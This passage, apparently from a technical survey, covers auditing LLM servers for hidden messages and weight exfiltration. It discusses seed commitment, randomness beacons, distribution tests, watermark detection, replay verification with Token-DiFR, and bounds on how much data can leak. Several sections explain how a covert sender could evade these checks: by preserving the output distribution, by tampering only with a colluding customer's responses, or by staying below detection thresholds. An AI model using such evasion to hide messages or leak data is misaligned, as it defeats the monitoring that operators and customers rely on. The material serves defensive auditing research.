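The deployer still chose the master seed and could have hidden a message in it. But this works only once, just as a signer can hide information in a public key only once, and the message has to exist before the service starts. The serial numbers leave a larger gap, because a deployer who can skip numbers or decide which customer gets which one can choose among the committed seeds. The auditor therefore needs a complete record of which number went with which request, including failed requests.

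Desmedt's approach also works for seeds. The deployer commits to a number before the auditor supplies another, and they combine the two by writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 from the deployer and 0110 from the auditor give 1101. More parties can contribute, and the result is random if at least one of them is honest.

A party who dislikes the result can refuse to open its commitment and blame a technical fault. If the others then start again, that party has effectively had two seeds to choose from. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that protocols of this kind can't remove such bias completely when half or more of the participants may be dishonest. An auditor can limit the damage by recording every aborted attempt and penalising repeated failures. A customer may be a poor choice of contributor, despite seeming a natural one, because in Rinberg and colleagues'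 scenario the customer may be the receiver and work with the intruder.

**Public randomness beacons** publish new random numbers at regular intervals for anyone to use. NIST runs one that issues 512 bits every minute with a signature and a time stamp. A server could derive each seed from the request's serial number and the latest beacon value, which no party to the conversation would have picked. Any auditor could check the derivation years later.

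Users of a beacon have to trust its operator, and some may not trust one run by the agency that standardised Dual EC. Combining beacons from independent operators reduces this problem. So does using a beacon that several organisations produce jointly, since a few dishonest members can't determine its value. But a sender whose server may delay a request until the next value appears can still choose between two seeds, just as the NSA could in theory have waited for a convenient second on the clock.

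Beacon values are also public, so anyone who has the model can compute a response once they know the value and the request. A system can prevent people from tailoring requests to a value by always using the first value published after the request arrives. But if the beacon updates once a minute, users could wait up to a minute for a response to start, which is too slow for a chatbot.

**Verifiable random functions** keep the seeds unpredictable to outsiders. Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced them in 1999. The holder of a secret key can turn any input, such as a serial number, into a random-looking value and prove that the value is correct. Anyone with the matching public key can check the proof, but can't compute the value without the secret key. For each input, exactly one value passes the check.

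A deployer who uses a verifiable random function can prove that each seed followed a fixed rule, unlike the ElGamal signer, who only promises to derive k by such a rule. The deployer still has freedom in choosing the key and the inputs, so it can try many keys before publishing one, and can compute future seeds and arrange the requests to suit them. Including a beacon value or an auditor's number in each input makes this planning much harder, but reintroduces the delay or the extra participant.

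**An isolated sampler** is a small, separate machine that holds the random numbers and draws each token. The server sends it the probabilities and gets back a token. Like Russell and colleagues' division of programs, this separates the part that produces random numbers from the part that handles secrets. An intruder on the main server can't see or choose the next random number, and the small machine is easier to inspect than a whole serving system. But the server has to query the sampler for every token, which could slow the service, and someone has to guard the sampler.

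The server still supplies the probabilities. If it reports a probability of 100% for the token it wants, the sampler will select that token, however good its random numbers are. The server could also alter the text after the draw, unless the sampler sends the response directly to the customer. The sampler could detect false probabilities only by running a trusted copy of the model, which would mean repeating most of the server's computation.

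## What an auditor can learn from outputs alone

An auditor who has no seeds, and no say in how the server chooses them, can still examine the responses. Some auditors also have a trusted copy of the model, from which they can compute the probability of every token. Researchers designed most of the tests that work under these conditions to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. The same tests can catch a covert sender who changes how often the model uses particular words.

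### Flagging improbable text

An intruder could simply send stolen data as plain text, and Rinberg and colleagues describe two cheap defences against this. One is to search responses for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of numbers, which a sender can easily avoid by encoding the data another way. The other is a perplexity filter. The auditor trains a reference model on ordinary traffic and uses its probabilities to measure how surprising each response is. If a response has N tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_N, its perplexity is

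2^[(1/N) · Σ_t log2(1/p_t)]

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise per token in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as picks from eight equally likely options.

Honest text in the four-token example has an average surprise of 1.75 bits, which gives a perplexity of about 3.4. A sender who uses all four tokens equally often raises the average to 2.25 bits and the perplexity to about 4.8, and an auditor would notice this in a long response.

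A sender who keeps the model's probabilities also keeps the average surprise at 1.75 bits. A careless sender can pass too, for example by never using D and using C twice as often. The perplexity stays the same because C and D are equally surprising, although counting the tokens would expose the sender. The filter also has to let through honest text that happens to be unusual, and Rinberg and colleagues say that a capable sender can easily keep the perplexity low.

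### Comparing two sets of responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole distributions. They send the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model, and test whether the two sets of responses could come from the same distribution. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a function k that measures how similar two responses are:

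MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are responses from the trusted copy, y and y′ are responses from the service, and E stands for the average. If the two distributions are the same, responses from different sources are as similar as responses from the same source, and the MMD is zero.

For single tokens, k can be defined as 1 when two tokens match and 0 when they don't. Two honest draws in the four-token example match 34.4% of the time. Two draws from the sender who uses all tokens equally match 25% of the time, as do an honest draw and a draw from this sender. The MMD is therefore 0.344 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25, or about 0.094.

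Long responses almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two responses have the same token. They repeat the calculation many times with two sets of responses from the unaltered model to see how large a value chance alone can produce. Their main experiment used 25 prompts, about ten responses per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The altered models included some with a common watermark and some that were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save money. The median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%.

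"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports audits of 31 versions of Meta's Llama models offered by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. For eleven versions, the distribution of outputs differed from that of the weights Meta had released. In one example, Perplexity's version completed a book citation with the same publisher and year all three times, while the completions from Meta's weights varied. Quantisation, a watermark or a wrongly applied setting could explain such a difference, so it is weak evidence of a hidden message.

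*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less encouraging results. The test's power to detect quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The paper also reports large MMD values between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, Together AI, and attributes them to differences in serving software. Together AI had passed every test that Gao and colleagues ran. Liang, one of those colleagues, co-founded the company, which did not see their results before release.

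Counting matches position by position can also miss differences between distributions, because the result depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose an honest response consists of two independent coin flips, and a sender always makes the second flip equal the first. Heads still comes up half the time in each position, so the MMD is zero, even though two of the four possible responses never occur. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be zero for distributions that differ, but they prefer it because measures that can in principle detect every difference have little power with small samples.

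The problem is easier when there are only a few possible outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an AI agent's choice of tools, where any difference in the choices becomes detectable with enough samples. But a message hidden in the wording of the agent's answers need not affect which tools it uses.

### Ranking one response among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to be hard for a dishonest provider to recognise. A provider who notices unusual test prompts could use the advertised model to answer only those. The auditor therefore takes prompts from real conversations, sends each one to the service only once, and collects 100 responses to the same prompt from a trusted copy of that model.

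They score each response by looking up how high each of its tokens ranked among the trusted copy's predictions, and averaging the logarithms of the ranks. Then they note where the service's score falls among the 100 trusted scores. An honest service's response is just another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere from the bottom to the top. Over 100 prompts these positions, written as fractions between 0 and 1, should spread out evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

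ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]²

where r_1 to r_n are the fractions in increasing order. A service that uses unusually improbable words produces too many fractions near 1, which makes the sum large.

Zhu and colleagues mixed honest responses with responses from an altered model, varied the altered share from 0% to 100%, and averaged the detection rate over all the mixtures. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for three models with weights stored in 4 bits, and 0.86 to 0.90 for models with a hidden prompt meant to override their safety training. With weights stored in 8 bits, it was 0.13 for one model and 0.05 for the other two, and false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05.

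The ranking test is less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. One provider left out the space at the start of each response, and the MMD test reported a difference every time. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it reported a difference 21% of the time. An auditor looking for hidden messages may want a test that is sensitive to such details, since spaces can carry information too. A single score also can't fully describe a response, so a sender could in theory change the text without changing the distribution of scores. Zhu and colleagues have not tried the ranking test on a provider who knows how it works.

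### Why a preserved distribution passes

Both tests check whether the service's responses follow the same distribution as the trusted copy's. A sender who preserves that distribution is therefore flagged only as often as an honest server, which is 5% of the time in these experiments.

Senders who do change the distribution can sometimes avoid detection if the auditor never samples the altered responses. For example, an intruder whose partner is a customer might tamper only with that customer's responses. An outside auditor who sends test prompts would then see only unaltered responses. A deployer who checks its own traffic has a better chance of detecting the tampering because it can sample every customer's responses.

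The 5% figure also assumes that each response is an independent draw. If a sender reuses random numbers, a common weakness in watermarks, each response can look normally sampled by itself even though the collection does not.

### Watermarks as hidden signals

In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the server samples from them (*My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*). The server replaces its random numbers with the output of a secret keyed function of the last few tokens. Nobody can distinguish these numbers from random ones without the key, but someone who has it can recompute them from the text.

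Suppose four tokens are equally likely. The function assigns each a number between 0 and 1, and the server picks the token with the highest number. The chosen tokens' numbers then average 0.8, while those for text from any other source average 0.5. The general rule also handles unequal probabilities. In tests, a prototype gave a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens. Aaronson notes that OpenAI could instead have stored every response in a database, but looking up a text there might reveal how other people were using the service.

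Aaronson's scheme uses the same random numbers whenever the same few tokens come before. A single response looks normally sampled, but someone who makes the model repeat a short passage many times will see the same continuations more often than the model's probabilities predict. Cryptographers call a watermark "distortion-free" if a single response has the model's original distribution when averaged over all possible keys. They call it undetectable only if no efficient test can reveal it to someone without the key, even after many queries of their own choosing. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) lists Aaronson's scheme as detectable.

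Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed the watermark in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* to meet the stricter standard. They claim that, without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the marked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, provided one-way functions exist. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* that the server generates unmarked text until it has enough entropy, then uses this opening as the input to the keyed function. Such an opening almost never occurs twice, so the function almost never repeats its numbers. If each possible opening has a probability of at most 1 in 2^128, the chance that any two of a billion responses share one is less than 1 in 10^20.

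Google DeepMind uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its chatbot Gemini. The server draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and picks one through a tournament decided by secret keyed scores. The company published the method in *Nature* in October 2024, along with a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. The test measured whether users noticed a loss of quality, and it is much easier to keep users from noticing that than to keep a statistician from detecting the watermark.

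In late 2025, Aaronson reported in *Theory and AI Alignment* that Gemini used a watermarking scheme "extremely similar" to his, but that Google gave few people access to the detection tool. OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's scheme, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor that didn't watermark its text.

### Announced marks and covert messages

Rinberg and colleagues place watermarks and steganography on one spectrum. One difference is consent, since customers can decide whether to accept an announced watermark, while a covert sender depends on someone not knowing about the signal. Secret watermarks fall in between. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* that providers may prefer secrecy because disclosure could put customers off and make the watermark easier to attack.

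A watermark only indicates a text's origin, while a covert message can convey anything the sender has access to, such as a customer's files, and is meant for a particular receiver.

A watermark usually carries a much smaller payload, but the difference is a matter of degree. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) proves that an undetectable watermark carrying only a yes or no can be used to build one that carries a longer message and is just as undetectable.

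An announced watermark makes an auditor's work harder. Gao and colleagues' test counts a watermark as a deviation from the original model, so an alarm may be due only to the watermark the deployer has already disclosed. An auditor who finds a keyed pattern but lacks the key also can't tell whether the announced watermark is the only signal in the text.

### How outsiders find watermarks

Gloaguen and colleagues developed tests for three families of watermark and tried them on seven open models. Each test needs only ordinary access to a chatbot.

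In the most common family of watermarks, the server secretly favours some tokens over others, depending on the few tokens that come before. Gloaguen and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit, and varied the digits just before the answer. The digits change which fruits a watermark favours, but hardly affect an unmarked model's choice. They estimated that the test takes 8,100 queries and costs $2.43 at the late-2024 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test also detected SynthID-Text in Gemma-7B, a small Google model.

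For each answer, a server using the second kind of watermark starts at a random point in a fixed list of secret numbers, so a list with 256 entries allows only 256 different answers to the same prompt. If a customer asks for the opening of a story 1,000 times, an unmarked model should give 1,000 different answers, while the marked one will give about 251. With 2,048 entries, it will give about 791. A single story can't reveal this repetition, but the test costs only 28 cents.

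Watermarks in the third family switch off when a passage recurs, which is meant to avoid such repetition. Gloaguen and colleagues exploited this by comparing the model's choices in new and repeated passages. With 150 queries, at a total cost of 10 cents, they detected these watermarks in 56% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the variant. Most of the tests still worked when the server left every second response unmarked. None of the tests detected a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro.

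Liu and colleagues instead told the model to begin its answer with a fixed string, such as "abcd", so that the keyed function always had the same input. They then measured whether changing the string shifted the answers to similar prompts in the same way, on a scale where 0 means no consistent effect and 1 means an identical one. The average score was 0.03 for unmarked models and 0.85 for models with Aaronson's watermark. The test gave stable results with 1,000 responses, but it missed watermarks that use a fixed list. Detecting those required a second version of the test and at least 10,000 responses.

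Some designs evaded detection, at least partly. When the server chose at random among eight keys, Liu and colleagues' measure fell as low as 0.07 in one setting, against 0.06 for an unmarked model. Using eight keys also made the mark less likely to survive rewording. Fewer keys may not hide the mark, since Gloaguen and colleagues still detected marks that used three. They did not test the watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, which generates text slowly and had no experimental validation. They tested a version of Aaronson's scheme that marks a token only if the preceding ones contain enough entropy. Raising the entropy threshold weakened their test faster than it weakened the mark.

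Most watermarks reuse their secret numbers because the detector has only the text, often a copied fragment, so the numbers must depend on nearby words or come from a list short enough to search. A covert sender and receiver who keep track of their messages don't need to reuse theirs. If they never do, as the one-time pad requires, an auditor will find nothing by repeating queries.

### What customers of commercial services can see

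Customers of the large commercial providers usually see less than these tests require. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most users of such services did not receive the model's logits and got limited information at best, such as the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Interfaces differ between models and change often, so an auditor has to check what each one currently offers.

Probabilities reported by the suspect server are also weak evidence, because an intruder who controls the server can falsify them. A customer could still compare them with how often each token appears over many requests. This would expose a server whose outputs don't match its reported probabilities, but it wouldn't detect a sender who preserves the distribution.

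A seed would be of little use to most customers, even where an interface still accepts one. They would need a copy of the model to check an answer against the seed, and the companies keep the weights of their leading models private.

Without a trusted copy of the model, a customer can only compare a service's current responses with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues suggest using responses from an earlier date as the reference. This can show that the service has changed, but it can't expose a covert channel that was already present when the customer collected the reference responses.

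### What to conclude from a clean result

A clean test result makes a covert channel that distorts the output distribution less likely. How much less depends on the test's power, which researchers have measured mainly on quantised and otherwise altered models. Suppose an auditor starts out 80% sure that a server is honest, and assigns a 10% probability to a sender who distorts the distribution and 10% to one who preserves it. If the test catches the distorting sender 77% of the time and has a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result lowers the probability of a distorting sender from 10% to about 2.6%. It slightly raises the probability of a distribution-preserving sender, to about 10.8%, because it makes distortion less likely.

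## Replaying responses with a recorded seed

A recorded seed makes it possible to catch a sender who preserves the model's distribution, which tests on outputs alone can't do. For a given model, prompt, settings and seed, the sampling software should produce one particular token at each step, so an auditor can check whether each token is correct, not just likely.

Suppose a server in the four-token example uses the inverse probability transform and the seed gives a draw of 0.6, so the correct token is B. If the response contains A instead, an auditor without the seed sees nothing odd, because the model gives A a probability of one half. An auditor with the seed sees that the token should have been B. It doesn't help the sender to use A exactly as often as an honest server would, because this auditor checks each token separately.

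Replay means recomputing a response on trusted equipment with the recorded seed and comparing the result with the original token by token. Replay would leave a sender no choice of tokens if all computers agreed exactly, but two machines running the same model compute slightly different logits because they round at different points. A token that differs on replay only for this reason is called a benign mismatch. Benign mismatches are hard to tell from deliberate ones.

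### One pass through the finished response

In the system Rinberg and colleagues propose, a server at the edge of the data centre logs every prompt, response and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random. For each one, it runs the prompt and response through the model in a single forward pass to get the logits at every position. It then regenerates the random numbers from the seed, works out which token the software should have picked at each position, and compares it with the logged token.

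The verification server predicts each token from the preceding tokens in the logged response, not from its own earlier predictions. Otherwise, one benign mismatch would spoil the rest of the comparison. For example, if the original server generated "glad" and the verification server continued from its own prediction, "happy", the two texts would soon have little in common.

Replay also takes less computing time than generating the original response, because a model has to generate tokens one after another but can process a finished text in parallel. Rinberg and colleagues say that this typically gives 3 to 10 times the throughput.

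Counting matches is the simplest way to compare the tokens, but a score based on how far the served token was from being picked is better. A count treats a near tie the same as a token that honest sampling would not have produced. If the auditor tolerated mismatches, each one could carry up to log2 of the vocabulary size, or about 16 bits, of hidden information.

Karvonen and colleagues call their score Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It applies to software that uses the Gumbel-max trick. For each token i, the verifier adds random noise g_i, scaled by the temperature T, to the logit z_i. This picks the same token as adding unscaled noise to the logarithm of the token's probability. If v is the token with the highest total and c is the token the server claims to have picked, the score is

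gap = (z_v + T · g_v) − (z_c + T · g_c)

The gap is zero when the two tokens match. Suppose token A has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, while token B has a logit of 1.5 and noise of 0.9. At temperature 1, the totals are 2.1 for A and 2.4 for B, so B is the correct token. A server that outputs A leaves a gap of 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the totals would be 2.05 and 1.95, and A would be correct, so the verifier needs the exact settings as well as the seed. If top-k or top-p filtering should have removed the served token, the gap is infinite, and the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum so that one extreme value doesn't dominate the average.

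How suspicious a gap of 0.3 is depends on the model and the hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed honest responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, only about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model from Alibaba, about one honest token in 100 had a gap above 0.6 when the original server used an older type of graphics processor than the verifier. An auditor therefore has to measure the gaps in responses from trusted machines before setting a threshold.

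If the software uses the inverse probability transform, the corresponding score depends on how close the random draw fell to the served token's stretch of the line. In the four-token example, a draw of 0.501 should give B. A tiny error in A's probability could move the boundary enough to give A instead, but it wouldn't change the result for a draw of 0.6.

### What replay catches

Karvonen and colleagues tested the score on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, under nine configurations per model. Five were honest and differed only in the processor type, how the work was split among processors, or the serving program. The other four each had one fault: weights stored in 4 bits, less precise storage of intermediate results, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

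The wrong seed is the most relevant fault here because, like a careful sender, it leaves the model's distribution unchanged. The table compares honest responses with those from the wrong seed. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token, calculated with natural logarithms, and doesn't depend on the seed.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens, right seed | 99% | 99% | 95% to nearly 100% |
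| Matching tokens, wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |
| Average gap, right seed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Average gap, wrong seed | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Cross-entropy, right seed | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Cross-entropy, wrong seed | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The often quoted figure of more than 98% matching tokens holds for the two smaller models, but not for every honest configuration of the largest one. A high match rate is also less informative than it seems, because at least three quarters of the tokens matched even with the wrong seed. Those tokens were so predictable that almost any random number would have produced them. The seed matters at the remaining positions, where a sender would have had a choice of token.

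Cross-entropy is almost identical whether the seed is right or wrong, so it can't detect a wrong seed, but Token-DiFR detected one reliably after 100 to 500 tokens. Success was measured as the probability that a batch of tokens sampled with the wrong seed scores higher than a batch sampled with the right one, which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this probability was 0.57 with one token, 0.87 with ten, 0.98 with 30 and 0.9999 with 100. A typical chatbot answer is therefore long enough to expose a server that ignores the seed for every token.

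Cross-entropy is also easy to fool by adjusting the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues took a model with 4-bit weights, which raise the average surprise, and lowered the temperature until the average was back to normal. Cross-entropy tests then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the fault. An auditor without the seed may still have no better option than cross-entropy, and it outperformed the average Token-DiFR score at detecting the small temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

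A sender who deviates only occasionally is harder to catch. In another experiment, the software ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and chose at random between the top two. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap didn't distinguish this fault from ordinary variation between machines. A score that counted only the largest gaps separated the two perfectly, but it needed 10,000 tokens. These faults are stand-ins for a sender, since none of the experiments hid a message. A sender who knew the threshold could also try to stay below it.

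### Limiting what gets through

Rinberg and colleagues ask how much data any intruder could get past the check, whatever its strategy. They define a game between an intruder on the server, an outside receiver and a warden. The intruder and the receiver may prepare together before a random seed and a random string of n bits, which stands for the model's weights, are drawn. The intruder sees both and writes a response of at most ℓ tokens. The warden examines the response and the seed, and the intruder loses if the warden flags the response. Otherwise, the receiver must reconstruct all n bits from the response.

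The warden's rule is secure if it flags honest responses with probability at most α, and if no pair of intruder and receiver can win much more often than by guessing, which succeeds with probability 1/2^n. In one version of the game, the receiver also gets the seed.

The most general of the three bounds covers a receiver who has the seed. The warden accepts a response only if ordinary numerical noise could plausibly have produced it under that seed. Because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, only a limited number of responses can be that plausible, and the intruder can send information only by choosing among them. If the warden tolerates an average surprise of 0.1 bits per token, a 500-token response can carry at most 50 bits. The theorem also limits the false-alarm rate, but that limit exceeds 100% for any threshold strict enough to restrict the leak, so the rate has to be measured.

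The other two bounds assume that the receiver doesn't have the seed, and they simplify how replay works. At each position, the warden accepts only one token with probability 1 − p, and accepts q different tokens with probability p. Rinberg and colleagues estimate from their experiments that p is about 0.02 and q is 2. An intruder then has a choice only at rare branching points, where rounding could tip the result either way. If the intruder has limited time to search for favourable responses, the leak is, with very high probability, at most

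ℓ · (p + δ) · log2 q bits

where δ is a small margin for lucky finds. Leaving δ aside, this gives 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token response. A 256-bit key would take 12,800 tokens, compared with at least 223 at the average entropy that Gaure and colleagues measured.

This bound requires each random number to depend on all the tokens before it. The intruder then has to work through each alternative response separately to find its branching points. The operator can limit this search by requiring the server to deliver tokens at a minimum speed.

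The remaining bound relies on a trusted machine that releases each random number only after the server has settled on the previous token. Rinberg and colleagues present this bound as the stronger guarantee. But for the same p and q, their printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token, far more than 0.02, so the formula probably contains an error.

All of these estimates come from ordinary prompts. An intruder whose partner is a customer can choose the prompts, and some prompts may produce many more near ties. Rinberg and colleagues do not settle whether such prompts exist, or whether near ties cluster instead of occurring independently.

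### From one day to two hundred

Rinberg and colleagues generated up to 500 tokens for each of 500 real user prompts, with four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. At each position they counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted. An intruder can hide nothing at a position with one acceptable token, one bit at a position with two, and two bits at a position with four. The sum of these bits over all positions is the most that a response could carry.

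The likelihood estimate wrongly rated about 0.1% of correctly sampled Qwen3-30B-A3B tokens as maximally suspicious. A second check therefore uses the served token's rank among the model's raw logits. A token that fails the likelihood test but ranks in the top eight counts as suspicious and can carry at most three bits. A token that fails both tests counts as dangerous.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the system cut the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5% of the maximum, a slowdown of at least 200 times. If a model is one terabyte and the service sends a terabyte of text a day, stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, the company might have found the intruder or replaced the model. The protection weakened slightly for prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

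The one-day baseline assumes an intruder who can use the full capacity of every token, about 16 bits. This would produce gibberish that a simple perplexity filter would catch. A sender who preserves the model's distribution is much slower, even without replay. The cross-entropy of 0.27 that Karvonen and colleagues measured for the same model corresponds to about 0.4 bits per token, which would stretch the theft to about 40 days. Since 0.5% of 16 bits is 0.08 bits, replay would slow this sender by a factor of about five rather than 200. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different prompts. It also understates the benefit of replay, since a real sender would probably not reach the 0.08-bit ceiling, while existing schemes come close to using all the entropy.

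Rinberg and colleagues give two different false-alarm rates for this result, even in the version of March 2026. The abstract puts the rate below 10^−2, or 1%, and the introduction puts it at 10^−2 percent, or 0.01%. Their charts show the rate in percent, which suggests the introduction is right. The rate applies to single tokens, so about one in 20 honest 500-token responses would contain a token wrongly classed as dangerous if the rate is 0.01%, and nearly all would if it is 1%.

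Even at the lower rate, a company can't treat every alarm as an attack. It has to combine the scores of many tokens, by user, by machine or over a period, and each grouping helps detect a different kind of intruder. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the related problem of monitoring over time. A company could also withhold each response until it passes the check and regenerate any that fail, but it would then have to replay all of its traffic before delivery.

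### What the auditor has to trust

The bounds hold only if the verification server runs the right code. An intruder who breaks into the main servers may be able to reach this one too. Rinberg and colleagues argue that it is easier to defend because it can be slow and simple. It could be run by a different team, use a copy of the software from before the break-in, and have almost no connection to the outside. The server holds a copy of the weights, so it is also a target for theft, but it only needs to send out its verdicts. A company can therefore restrict its outgoing traffic far more tightly than a chatbot's.

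The logs must record the responses that were actually sent, so the logging has to happen outside the suspected server. An intruder who controls the log could record the unaltered response and send a different one, and the replay would still match the log. To protect records from later changes, Rinberg and colleagues suggest publishing hashes of them to several independent systems, so that an intruder would have to alter every copy. Each outgoing message also needs a matching request, or the server could send extra messages that never enter the log.

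The intruder must not be able to predict which responses the auditor will check. A small random sample is then enough to include some of the responses used in a large theft. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. A service that sends a terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte responses sends 500 million responses a day, so the larger sample is about one in 40,000 of them.

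Sampling works against someone stealing a terabyte, who has to alter a great many messages, but does little against someone who wants to send one encryption key or one fact about a customer. If a single message is enough, an auditor who samples one in 40,000 will almost certainly miss it. Replaying all traffic would close this gap but take much more compute. Even then, a response that passes could still carry a few bits at its branching points.

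The bounds also don't cover side channels such as timing, so a company has to handle these separately, for example by releasing text at a steady pace. Finally, the seeds have to come from a source the intruder can't influence, which is the purpose of committing to them in advance.

An announced watermark makes tests on outputs harder to interpret, but it interferes less with replay. If the verification server has the watermark key, it can reproduce marked choices as well as ordinary ones, so any further signal would show up as a mismatch.

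### When the deployer is the suspect

The system described so far protects a company against an intruder. The company already has the weights, prompts and seeds, and it wants the check to work. If the company itself is the suspect, someone else needs access to all three, and the company's own records are weaker evidence.

| | Deployer checks its own servers | Customer checks a provider of an open model | Outside auditor checks a closed model |
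|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Deployer has them | Anyone can download them | Auditor needs access to a guarded secret |
| Prompts | In the deployer's logs | Customer has them, except for instructions the provider adds | In the deployer's logs, with customers' private data |
| Seeds | From a trusted generator | From the customer, if the provider allows it | From a source the deployer can't steer |
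| Record of what was sent | From a logging machine outside the suspected server | Customer has it | From customers, or from a log the deployer can't alter |

Replaying responses is easier with open models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a customer needs to know the provider's sampling method and be able to set the seed for each request. vLLM already allows this, and its main sampling logic is only a few dozen lines long. They recommend that providers of open models agree on a standard method, so customers don't have to write a separate checker for each provider.

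A customer who can't control the seed can still replay answers at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about half a million tokens from each. The results for Groq and Silicon Flow fitted the numerical precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference. Two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format with an older set of standing instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. An auditor can't use replay to distinguish a harmless change in the prompt from a change in the model without the exact text that the model received.

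A dishonest provider could also behave correctly at temperature zero and cheat at every other setting. Replaying responses at normal temperatures closes this loophole, but it doesn't check the prompt itself. A provider that adds hidden instructions can choose wording that influences the answer without causing a mismatch. An auditor who suspects the provider therefore needs to know where every part of the prompt came from.

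Outsiders can't replay a closed model's responses themselves. An independent inspector could run the replay on a machine inside the company's data centre, but would have to establish that the company hadn't tampered with the machine or swapped the weights. The inspector would also see customers' conversations. These difficulties are the main reason for interest in evidence that people can check without the weights.

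### Why activation fingerprints don't cover sampling

A verifier can check activation fingerprints, which are compact records of a model's internal numbers, without the seed, but still needs the weights to recompute them. TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR instead compresses all the values by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know.

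Fingerprints are very good at detecting the wrong model. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed about 300. Fingerprints measure the underlying numbers directly, so they can reveal small errors that often leave the token unchanged.

Fingerprints can't expose dishonest sampling, because a sender can compute valid ones for any text. The results of Karvonen and colleagues support this. At a false-alarm rate of up to 1%, Activation-DiFR scored 0.51 on responses with the wrong seed, where 0.5 is chance, and using 16 tokens instead of one didn't improve the score. For critical uses, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining fingerprints, which check the model's computation, with Token-DiFR, which checks the sampling.

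### What cryptographic proofs cost

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a verifier check a response without having the weights or rerunning the model. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a hash. For each response, it computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to the prompt, produce that response. Anyone can check the proof with far less work than running the model. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so the weights remain secret. To check sampling as well, the proof must also cover the seed and the rule for drawing tokens.

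These proofs take a lot of computing time because the provider has to show that every step was correct, including each rounding. Karvonen and colleagues called them impractical in 2025. They cited zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and an estimate that 2,000 tokens would therefore take 18 days. That estimate appears far too high. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens, so multiplying by the number of tokens counts the same work repeatedly.

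Costs have fallen considerably since then. Sable, Solberg's own system, runs on one graphics processor and takes 92.5 seconds to prove a request of 4,096 tokens, prompt included, on a model with 32 billion parameters. That is 50 times as long as computing the tokens with Sable's own serving software, and about 90 times as long as computing them with a faster conventional program. The proof costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. It involves 108 billion table lookups and takes up 135 megabytes. One processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

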